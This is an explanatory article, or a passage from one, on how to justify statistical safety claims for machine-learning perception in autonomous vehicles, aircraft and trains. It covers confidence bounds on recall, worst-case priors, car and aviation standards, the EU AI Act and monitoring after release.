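Using less detailed data can also seem cautious. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines a monitor that either allows a vehicle's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly (a false positive, with probability P per decision) or by failing to intervene when necessary (a false negative, with probability Q). The assessor wants to limit the total, P + Q.

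Sorting failures into the two types takes work. If the vehicle brakes and nothing happens, someone must reconstruct what would have happened without braking. A log may therefore record only that k failures occurred in n decisions. The probability of that record is proportional to

(P + Q)^k × (1 − P − Q)^(n − k)

If the log distinguishes k₁ false positives from k₂ false negatives, the probability is instead proportional to

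P^k₁ × Q^k₂ × (1 − P − Q)^(n − k₁ − k₂)

If there are no failures, both expressions reduce to (1 − P − Q)^n, so it makes no difference whether the log records failure types. In that case, the simple formula for the minimum confidence still applies, with the total failure probability in place of the miss rate.

After a failure, the two expressions can give very different results. Salako and Muhammad prove four theorems, one for each combination of log and prior knowledge. In each, the assessor has some confidence that the monitor meets its target and can justify either a floor for the total failure probability or a separate floor for each type. Suppose, for example, that the assessor is 90% confident that the total is at most 0.1% and wants 95% confidence that it is at most 1%. The floor is 0.02% for the total, or 0.01% for each type. The monitor fails once.

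| Prior knowledge | Type not recorded | Type recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Floor for the total only | 475 decisions | Confidence stays at zero |
| Floor for each type | 475 decisions | 592 decisions |

Suppose the recorded failure is a false positive. In the worst case, a monitor that meets the target produces almost only false negatives, so a false positive from it would be very unlikely. The lower right cell therefore requires more evidence. If the assessor has set a floor only for the total, a monitor that meets the target might never produce a false positive. Observing one then rules out every such monitor, and no number of later successes can restore the confidence. The calculation without types misses this possibility because it uses only the sum of P and Q.

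Salako and Muhammad's own example has much stricter targets. The assessor is 90% confident that the total failure probability is at most 1.09 in ten billion, and the floor for each type is one in a quadrillion (10⁻¹⁵). After about 900 billion clean decisions and one failure, the monitor needs roughly 10 trillion more clean decisions to regain 95% confidence if the analysis accounts for types, about a thousand times as many as if it ignores them.

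An assessor who has only the coarse log can get a safe answer by calculating the minimum confidence for every possible split of the failures and using the lowest. For two failures, the splits are two false positives, one of each type, or two false negatives. For any given prior, the confidence calculated without failure types is a weighted average of the confidences for the splits, so it can't be lower than the lowest of them. In the small example, the assessor would need 592 decisions instead of 475, or would have to accept zero confidence if there is no separate floor for each type.

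The size of these effects depends on the assumed values, and Salako and Muhammad recommend recalculating with other defensible ones. They also tested the independence assumption for a monitor without failures, using a target of 0.01% and a claim of 1%. Any doubt about independence eventually drove confidence towards zero, but this took longer when the doubt was small and the prior confidence was high. They did not model wrong labels, near misses or differences in severity, and their targets are illustrative and not derived from crash rates. The results apply only until the software or driving conditions change significantly.

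### Are worst-case priors artificial?

The least favourable priors look contrived. In the simplest case, the prior puts all its probability on two miss rates, exactly 0.1% and just above 1%, which matches nobody's beliefs. The least favourable prior can also change with the test results, although a prior is supposed to describe beliefs held before the test.

Salako and Muhammad accept both observations. In their 2025 paper, they explain that these priors do not represent the assessor's own beliefs, which appear only in the stated constraints. In their later paper, they add that an assessor can't choose such a prior in advance, but "could have held" these beliefs, because the evidence didn't exclude them. This is a good answer for a lower bound, because every prior that satisfies the constraints gives at least the reported confidence, whichever one is worst after the test. The artificial prior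 can therefore make the result too pessimistic but not too optimistic, as long as the stated beliefs and the statistical model are right.

A CBI result can be very pessimistic, as the zeros show. Salako and Muhammad call the complaint that a zero is "too" conservative misguided, because a zero shows what the evidence has failed to rule out. An assessor can make the result less pessimistic by justifying more detailed prior beliefs. As these approach a complete prior, the CBI result approaches the ordinary Bayesian one. For the sign classifier with a floor of 0.5%, the minimum confidence in a recall of at least 96% was only 15%. It rises to 92% if the assessor can also show that, of the 90% prior confidence, 60 points belong to miss rates between 1% and 2% and only 30 points to lower ones.

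## How should the choice be justified in a safety case?

A reviewer can't judge a claim of "recall at least 94%" in a safety case from the number alone. The number could be a confidence bound, a discounted opinion or a cautious guess. The requirement behind it could come from a hazard analysis, or someone could have picked it after seeing the test result. The report has to explain how the team got the number and where the requirement came from, and the team has to decide before the test which result would count as a pass.

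### A model statement

Suppose the makers of the highway pilot repeat Herd and Burton's test with better data. They record approaches to 480 different construction signs, chosen at random from those their vehicles pass by day in clear weather or rain, and the classifier recognises 470 in time. The ODD also allows snow and fog, which the recordings lack. A second random sample, of 480 signs from the whole ODD over a full year, happens to contain no sign in snow or fog. The safety case could then say:

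> This claim concerns construction signs on motorways within the ODD of the highway pilot, software version 3.1. The hazard is that the vehicle drives itself into roadworks because the classifier missed the sign. The classifier must recognise at least 95% of these signs before the last point at which the driver can safely take over. The hazard analysis allows five missed signs per 100,000 km, and vehicles meet at most 100 construction signs over that distance. One approach to one physical sign counts as one piece of evidence. The classifier recognised 470 of 480 signs in time (97.9%). With at least 95% confidence, its recall is at least 95.5%. This bound is the product of two exact lower bounds, each at 97.5% confidence: 96.2% for recall in the tested conditions, and 99.2% for the share of signs that stand in those conditions. The calculation counts every sign in untested conditions as missed.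 We assume that the signs are independent of one another, that both samples match the roads and seasons of operation, that the labels are correct, and that nobody used the test signs to train or choose the model. The claim lapses if the software, the camera or the ODD changes, if road authorities introduce a new sign design, or after 12 months without a new test that meets the requirement. We suspend the pilot at once if the classifier misses 30 or more signs in any later random sample of 480.

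The requirement in this statement is invented, but it shows why a reviewer needs to see how a requirement was derived. If vehicles met 120 construction signs per 100,000 km instead of 100, allowing the same five misses would require a recall of 95.8%, and the classifier would fail. If the figure of 100 is an estimate, the chance that it is wrong has to be counted along with the other two. The words "in time" restrict the count to misses that can lead to the hazard, much as Salay and colleagues' risk-aware metrics do.

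Two overlooked labelling errors could overturn the claim, because the combined bound would still be 95.2% with 11 misses but would fall to 94.9% with 12. A second person should therefore check all 480 labels.

Herd and Burton's published data support much less. They had about 16 signs, which could give a bound of 83% per sign at best, and they set no requirement to compare it with.

### Three possible outcomes

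The team should accept the classifier only if the lower bound meets the requirement. Comparing the measured recall with the requirement is too lenient. If the requirement is 95% and the test has 480 independent signs, a classifier with a true recall of 94% will score 95% or more about one time in five. With a 95% lower bound, a classifier that falls short of the requirement passes at most one time in 20.

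A result that does not pass can mean either that the model falls short of the requirement or that the test was too small to tell, and an upper bound distinguishes the two cases. If the model is correct on 470 out of 480 independent signs, the lower and upper bounds at 95% confidence are 96.5% and 98.9%.

| Required recall | Comparison | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | The lower bound is above the requirement | Shown to meet it |
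| 97.5% | The requirement lies between the bounds | Not shown |
| 99% | The upper bound is below the requirement | Shown to fail it |

In the middle row, the measured 97.9% would have passed. "Not shown" means the test was too small to decide, so the team can plan a larger one. "Shown to fail" means more testing will almost certainly not help, and the team has to improve the classifier, narrow the ODD or add a safeguard elsewhere. Patel and Jung attach much the same actions to their three outcomes for false detections. Neither "not shown" nor "shown to fail" gives the team evidence that the requirement is met, and failing to prove the classifier unsafe does not count in its favour.

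Where data are missing, the team has to assume whatever counts against the conclusion it is trying to support. To show that the classifier fails, for example, the team has to assume that it recognises every sign in untested conditions.

### What the car standards ask

ISO 21448 is one of two standards that deal with this kind of evidence for cars. It covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, for example because a detector performs poorly in glare. It requires the remaining risk of a driving function to meet acceptance criteria for the vehicle, and developers then derive targets for components such as the detector. The standard also contains an example of a statistical argument, but Patel and Jung point out that the example assumes a single environment and does not cover what holds in another.

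The other standard is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It applies to AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds, and ISO lists it as due for revision. Hawkins (2025) goes through it with a worked example in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, written for BSI, the British standards body. Under the standard, developers must identify and report to the designers of the surrounding system when the AI system does not fully meet its safety requirements, or meets them only for part of its input space. For the sign classifier, developers would report "no evidence for snow or fog" under the second case. The vehicle's designers can then restrict the pilot or add another source of information about roadworks.

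Hawkins's example is the stop-sign detector that Paterson and colleagues also describe. The detector must find the sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres and place it within 1.2 metres of its true position. Hawkins derives from these requirements that the trained model needs a mean average precision of at least 0.90, but gives no confidence level, interval or minimum sample size for either the 95% or the 0.90. The 99% in the requirement on false detections is a probability per frame, not a confidence level. A detector that found the sign in 95 of 100 frames would meet the 95% requirement as written, although the exact lower bound for that result is below 90% even if the frames are independent.

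The step from the 95% requirement to the model requirement of 0.90 is also weak. A detector that finds 90% of stop signs without a false alarm, and never finds the rest, scores about 0.90. It meets the model requirement but falls five points short of the 95% requirement. Hawkins asks developers to justify that the threshold satisfies the original requirements, and explains how to do so for the position of the sign. A safety case would need the same check for missed signs.

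Hawkins rightly wants people outside the development team to create the verification data, and adds images of extreme conditions and difficult combinations, such as an obscured sign in fog and low light. This makes the test better at finding weaknesses, but the team then has to weight each condition by exposure or report the conditions separately. In the example, the chosen model keeps a mean average precision of at least 0.9 up to a haze level of 0.5 on an artificial scale. This limit is useful to report under ISO/PAS 8800 if someone can say how much real fog corresponds to 0.5.

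### From a flight objective to a recall

Aviation starts with a limit on how often an adverse event may happen. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, shows how such a limit can become a recall requirement. The example is a system that watches for "no entry" signs while an aircraft taxis and warns the crew. It may fail to confirm a sign in at most 2 of 10,000 taxi operations. A neural network examines 12 images during the approach, and the system confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least six. If p is the chance of a miss in each image and the images are independent, then

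chance of not confirming the sign = sum over i from 7 to 12 of C(12, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(12 − i)

This reaches 2 in 10,000 when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the limit lower, at 0.1, so the network needs a recall of at least 0.9 in testing. A modest recall per image can therefore support a very strict objective for the aircraft, and reviewers can inspect every step of the derivation.

But it depends on misses being independent. Pai acknowledges that misses in successive images are not, and argues that the assumption is acceptable for setting the requirement but not for verifying it. That defence is only partly convincing. A network that misses one sign in ten in every image, and finds the others in every image, meets the requirement with a recall of exactly 0.9, but the system fails in one operation out of ten, 500 times the permitted rate. Only a test of whole approaches would reveal this,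 and Pai does require the complete component to meet the original objective on dependent images. By the zero-miss rule, showing with 95% confidence that it meets that objective takes 14,978 independent approaches without a failure.

*Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) reports that the railway sector lacks comprehensive guidance on safety arguments for machine learning, and that analyses of what a train's perception system must achieve partly disagree. The German project safe.trAIn considers a 1% probability of failure on demand appropriate, which means the perception system may miss at most one in 100 of the obstacles it should detect. Detecting 299 independent obstacles without a miss would support that limit at 95% confidence.

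Comparing the system with a human driver could produce a very different requirement. One simple approach is to assume that a driver makes an error once in 1,000 hours, which sets a high standard. But Thomas and Conrad also cite a study of railway accidents which found that drivers could avoid only 30% of collisions even in good visibility. The choice of reference point can change the requirement far more than the choice between a 95% and a 99% bound, so the safety case should give at least as much space to justifying the reference point.

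### The EU's duty to declare accuracy

Article 15(3) of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to declare levels of accuracy, and the metrics used, in the instructions for use. It does not prescribe a confidence level or a lower bound, so a provider could declare 98% where the evidence supports only 95.5%.

The article does not apply directly to most perception models in cars. Article 2(2) exempts products covered by certain older EU laws, including those on motor vehicle approval and railways, from most of the Act. But the Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new technical rules under those laws. The duty could therefore apply to the highway pilot later, through the rules for automated vehicles.

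The Act as adopted set a date of 2 August 2026 for the high-risk uses it lists, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2027 for AI used as a safety component of a regulated product. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Providers that the article covers should take the date from the current consolidated text.

### What caution costs

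A strict rule rejects good systems as well as bad ones. The table shows how often classifiers of different quality would pass the model statement's test, which allows up to 11 misses in 480 signs. These rates assume the second sample again contains no signs outside the tested conditions.

| True recall | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 99% | over 99% |
| 98% | 74% |
| 97% | 22% |
| 96% | 3% |
| 95% | under 1% |

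A classifier with a true recall of 97% exceeds the requirement by two percentage points but still fails the test almost four times out of five. A larger test would make failure less likely. With about 630 signs, the classifier would have an 80% chance of passing if the team only had to show a recall of 95% with 95% confidence, without an allowance for gaps.

Separate claims for many conditions need much more data. Hawkins lists levels of rain, fog, glare, brightness, obstruction and damage that make 1,728 combinations, and asks for data on every viable one. To show 95% recall in each, with 95% confidence in each claim separately, a team would need up to 101,952 independent signs without a miss. No team is likely to collect that many, so it has to decide which conditions are dangerous enough to need their own bounds.

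Withholding a system can also lead to more deaths if the alternative is worse. A train's perception system that failed on 5% of obstacles would not meet safe.trAIn's objective, but it might prevent more collisions than a driver does. This is a reason to argue openly for a different requirement. Loosening the bound instead would make the same decision through a statistical choice, where few reviewers would notice it.

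Caution can also accumulate without anyone intending it. Pai calculates how many independent samples the aircraft example needs to ensure that a measured miss rate of 0.1 does not conceal a true rate above 0.124. The method uses Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any distribution and is therefore pessimistic:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Here ε is the tolerated difference between the measured and true rates, and δ is the permitted chance of exceeding ε. Pai sets δ at 0.001. The available difference is 0.024, which Pai halves as a safety margin.

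| Calculation | Independent samples |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding's inequality, half the tolerance | 26,393 |
| Hoeffding's inequality, full tolerance | about 6,600 |
| Binomial distribution (normal approximation), full tolerance | about 2,000 |

Each of these choices is defensible, but together they multiply the amount of data needed by 13. This is in addition to the earlier decision to lower the permitted miss rate from 0.124 to 0.1. Pai notes that other methods could allow smaller samples if their assumptions hold. A safety case should list every such margin in one place, so that the hazard analyst, the test engineer and the manager do not each add one for the same doubt.

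Finally, a single low number does not tell anyone what to fix. Each of these classifiers has a lower bound of about 94%:

| Evidence | Reason for the low bound | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| 470 of 480 images correct, with the effective sample size of 123 | Too few separate signs | Record more signs |
| 470 of 480 signs found, but 2.6% of signs stand in untested conditions | A gap in the data | Test those conditions or exclude them |
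| 9,440 of 10,000 signs found, with no gap | The classifier misses too many signs | Improve the classifier |

Retraining the first classifier would probably waste effort, and more recordings would hardly raise the third classifier's bound. The report should therefore keep the measured value beside the conservative one and include the size of each deduction.

### Does a number for confidence mean anything?

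The model statement claims "at least 95% confidence". Some safety researchers object to such figures because an argument can fail for reasons that no calculation includes. *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (Cheng, Schuster and Burton, 2021) gives the example of a pedestrian detector whose boxes are sometimes too small to cover the whole person. Added software enlarges every box by the largest factors that any training image needed, 1.9 times in width and 1.2 times in height.

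The argument for this software rests on the premises that the enlarged boxes cover every labelled pedestrian in the training data and that the training data represent the ODD faithfully. When the researchers translated the argument into formal logic and checked it with a theorem prover, the conclusion did not follow, because no premise stated that the labels cover the real pedestrians. The prover also needed the obvious rule that if A covers B and B covers C, then A covers C. If both original premises were certain, a method that combines confidence in the premises would have returned 100%, even though the conclusion could be false. Cheng and colleagues conclude that a combined figure is only an upper bound on the confidence that the argument justifies.

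NASA's broader critique, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, reviewed 12 techniques and found counterexamples for nine, including one that uses the same split into belief, disbelief and uncertainty as Subjective Logic. The other three were not tested, because two had no worked example that the reviewers could reproduce and the third's example did not suit the exercise. Under one of the techniques, confidence that a list of hazards was complete could fall from 99.9% to 0.01% while confidence in the system's safety fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%.

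Only two of the 12 techniques had any empirical support. In an experiment on one, 31 master's students judged the strength of short arguments on a five-point scale. Their repeated judgements differed by 0.6 to 1 point, and the technique's predictions differed from their judgements by about as much. But the researchers used the same data to tune the technique and to assess it. The other technique was supported by a survey in which 13 of 21 safety experts, after watching a presentation, agreed that it would lead to more accurate assessments. Neither study compared the stated confidence in claims with how often such claims turn out to be true.

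Bloomfield and Rushby reply that most of the counterexamples involve arguments that a reviewer should have rejected before calculating anything. They calculate probabilities only after checking an argument's logic and looking for specific reasons to doubt it, so an argument with 0.01% confidence in its list of hazards would never reach that stage. If it did, their formula would give a confidence of 0.009%, not 86.4%. They also defend numbers on practical grounds. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, people understood "fair chance" in different ways, which contributed to the failure. But they acknowledge that numbers can mislead too, citing the Challenger disaster, where managers relied on risk estimates that understated the engineers' uncertainty.

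This addresses the counterexamples but doesn't meet the demand for validation, because a formula that avoids absurd results can still give inaccurate ones. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves cite interviews and surveys in which few practitioners were enthusiastic about quantitative methods.

Separating two uses of probability makes much of the dispute easier to settle. A probability can be part of a claim, as in "95% confidence that the recall is at least 95.5%", or it can express how much someone believes the whole argument. The first has a statistical meaning that anyone can check by simulation, if the assumptions hold. The second also covers the chance that an assumption is false or missing, for which there is usually no data.

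The difference matters because the second kind can dominate. Bloomfield and Rushby give a simple formula for including it:

risk = P(argument correct) × (risk if correct) + P(argument wrong) × (risk if wrong)

Suppose the classifier misses 4.5% of signs if the argument in the model statement is correct, and all of them if it is wrong. With a 1% chance that the argument is wrong, the expected miss rate is 0.99 × 4.5% + 1% = 5.5%, which exceeds the 5% limit. With a 0.1% chance, it is 4.6%, which meets the limit. A test of 480 signs cannot establish which of these two chances is correct. The calculation is useful for showing how much an assumption matters, but it is a poor basis for accepting or rejecting the classifier. It is sounder to give a number for the recall, list the assumptions in words, and name the evidence and the person responsible for each.

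### Keeping the claim valid after release

Roads, signs and software change, so a bound describes past performance more reliably than future performance. The model statement therefore includes both an alarm, set at 30 or more misses in 480 signs, and a yearly test. The alarm rarely goes off by mistake, because a classifier with a recall of 95.5% would miss that many signs only about one time in 20. But a classifier whose recall had fallen to 94% would stay below 30 misses more than half the time. The yearly test catches such a drop better, because the claim lapses unless new evidence supports it.

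A faster method uses safety performance indicators, a term from UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products. Each indicator compares a measurement from operation with a threshold and belongs to one claim in the safety case. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* applies this to the detector of construction cones that found 2,334 cones and missed 106. Those counts come from tests before release. The researchers then ran the detector in a driving simulator and updated the claim about its performance in these steps:

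1. In each frame, calculate the share of cones within a set distance that the detector missed. A share of 50% or more is a violation.
2. After every ten frames, turn the number of frames with and without a violation into an opinion.
3. Add this evidence to the existing opinion about the detector.
4. If there were violations, also move some belief to disbelief, in proportion to the disbelief in the indicator.

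The last step makes the method react quickly. The raw counts give a belief in the claim of 95.6%. One violation in ten frames gives the indicator a disbelief of 1/12, or 8.3%. If the penalty moves that share of the belief, belief in the claim falls to 87.6%. Adding the ten frames to the counts instead would have lowered it by about 0.02 percentage points. Recovery is slow, taking about 4,400 frames without a violation. In the simulations, belief dropped after violations and gradually recovered, while a short night scene left more uncertainty because it supplied little evidence.

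The researchers chose this behaviour deliberately and describe the rule as non-Bayesian. The updated belief is therefore an alarm level, not a value to compare with a required recall. By the same calculation, ten violations spread evenly over 1,000 frames would reduce belief to about 47%, even though 99% of the frames complied.

The indicator can also strengthen the claim when it shouldn't. The tests before release counted cones, but the indicator counts frames, and a frame complies as long as the detector misses fewer than half of its cones. A detector that missed 40% of the cones in every frame would never cause a violation, so belief in the claim would rise. The published procedure also counts a frame without cones as a success, so driving on a road without cones would strengthen the claim too. Counting only frames with cones, and choosing a threshold that matches the required recall,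 would remove both faults.

Two further difficulties remain on real roads. The method assumes that successive windows of ten frames are independent, an assumption the researchers plan to relax. Misses are also harder to identify, because the exact position of every cone is known only in the simulator. The makers of the highway pilot could compare its detections with the road authorities' records of roadworks, and examine each time a driver took over near roadworks without being prompted. These checks won't find every miss, but a cluster of misses in one place would justify suspending the pilot there before the next yearly test.
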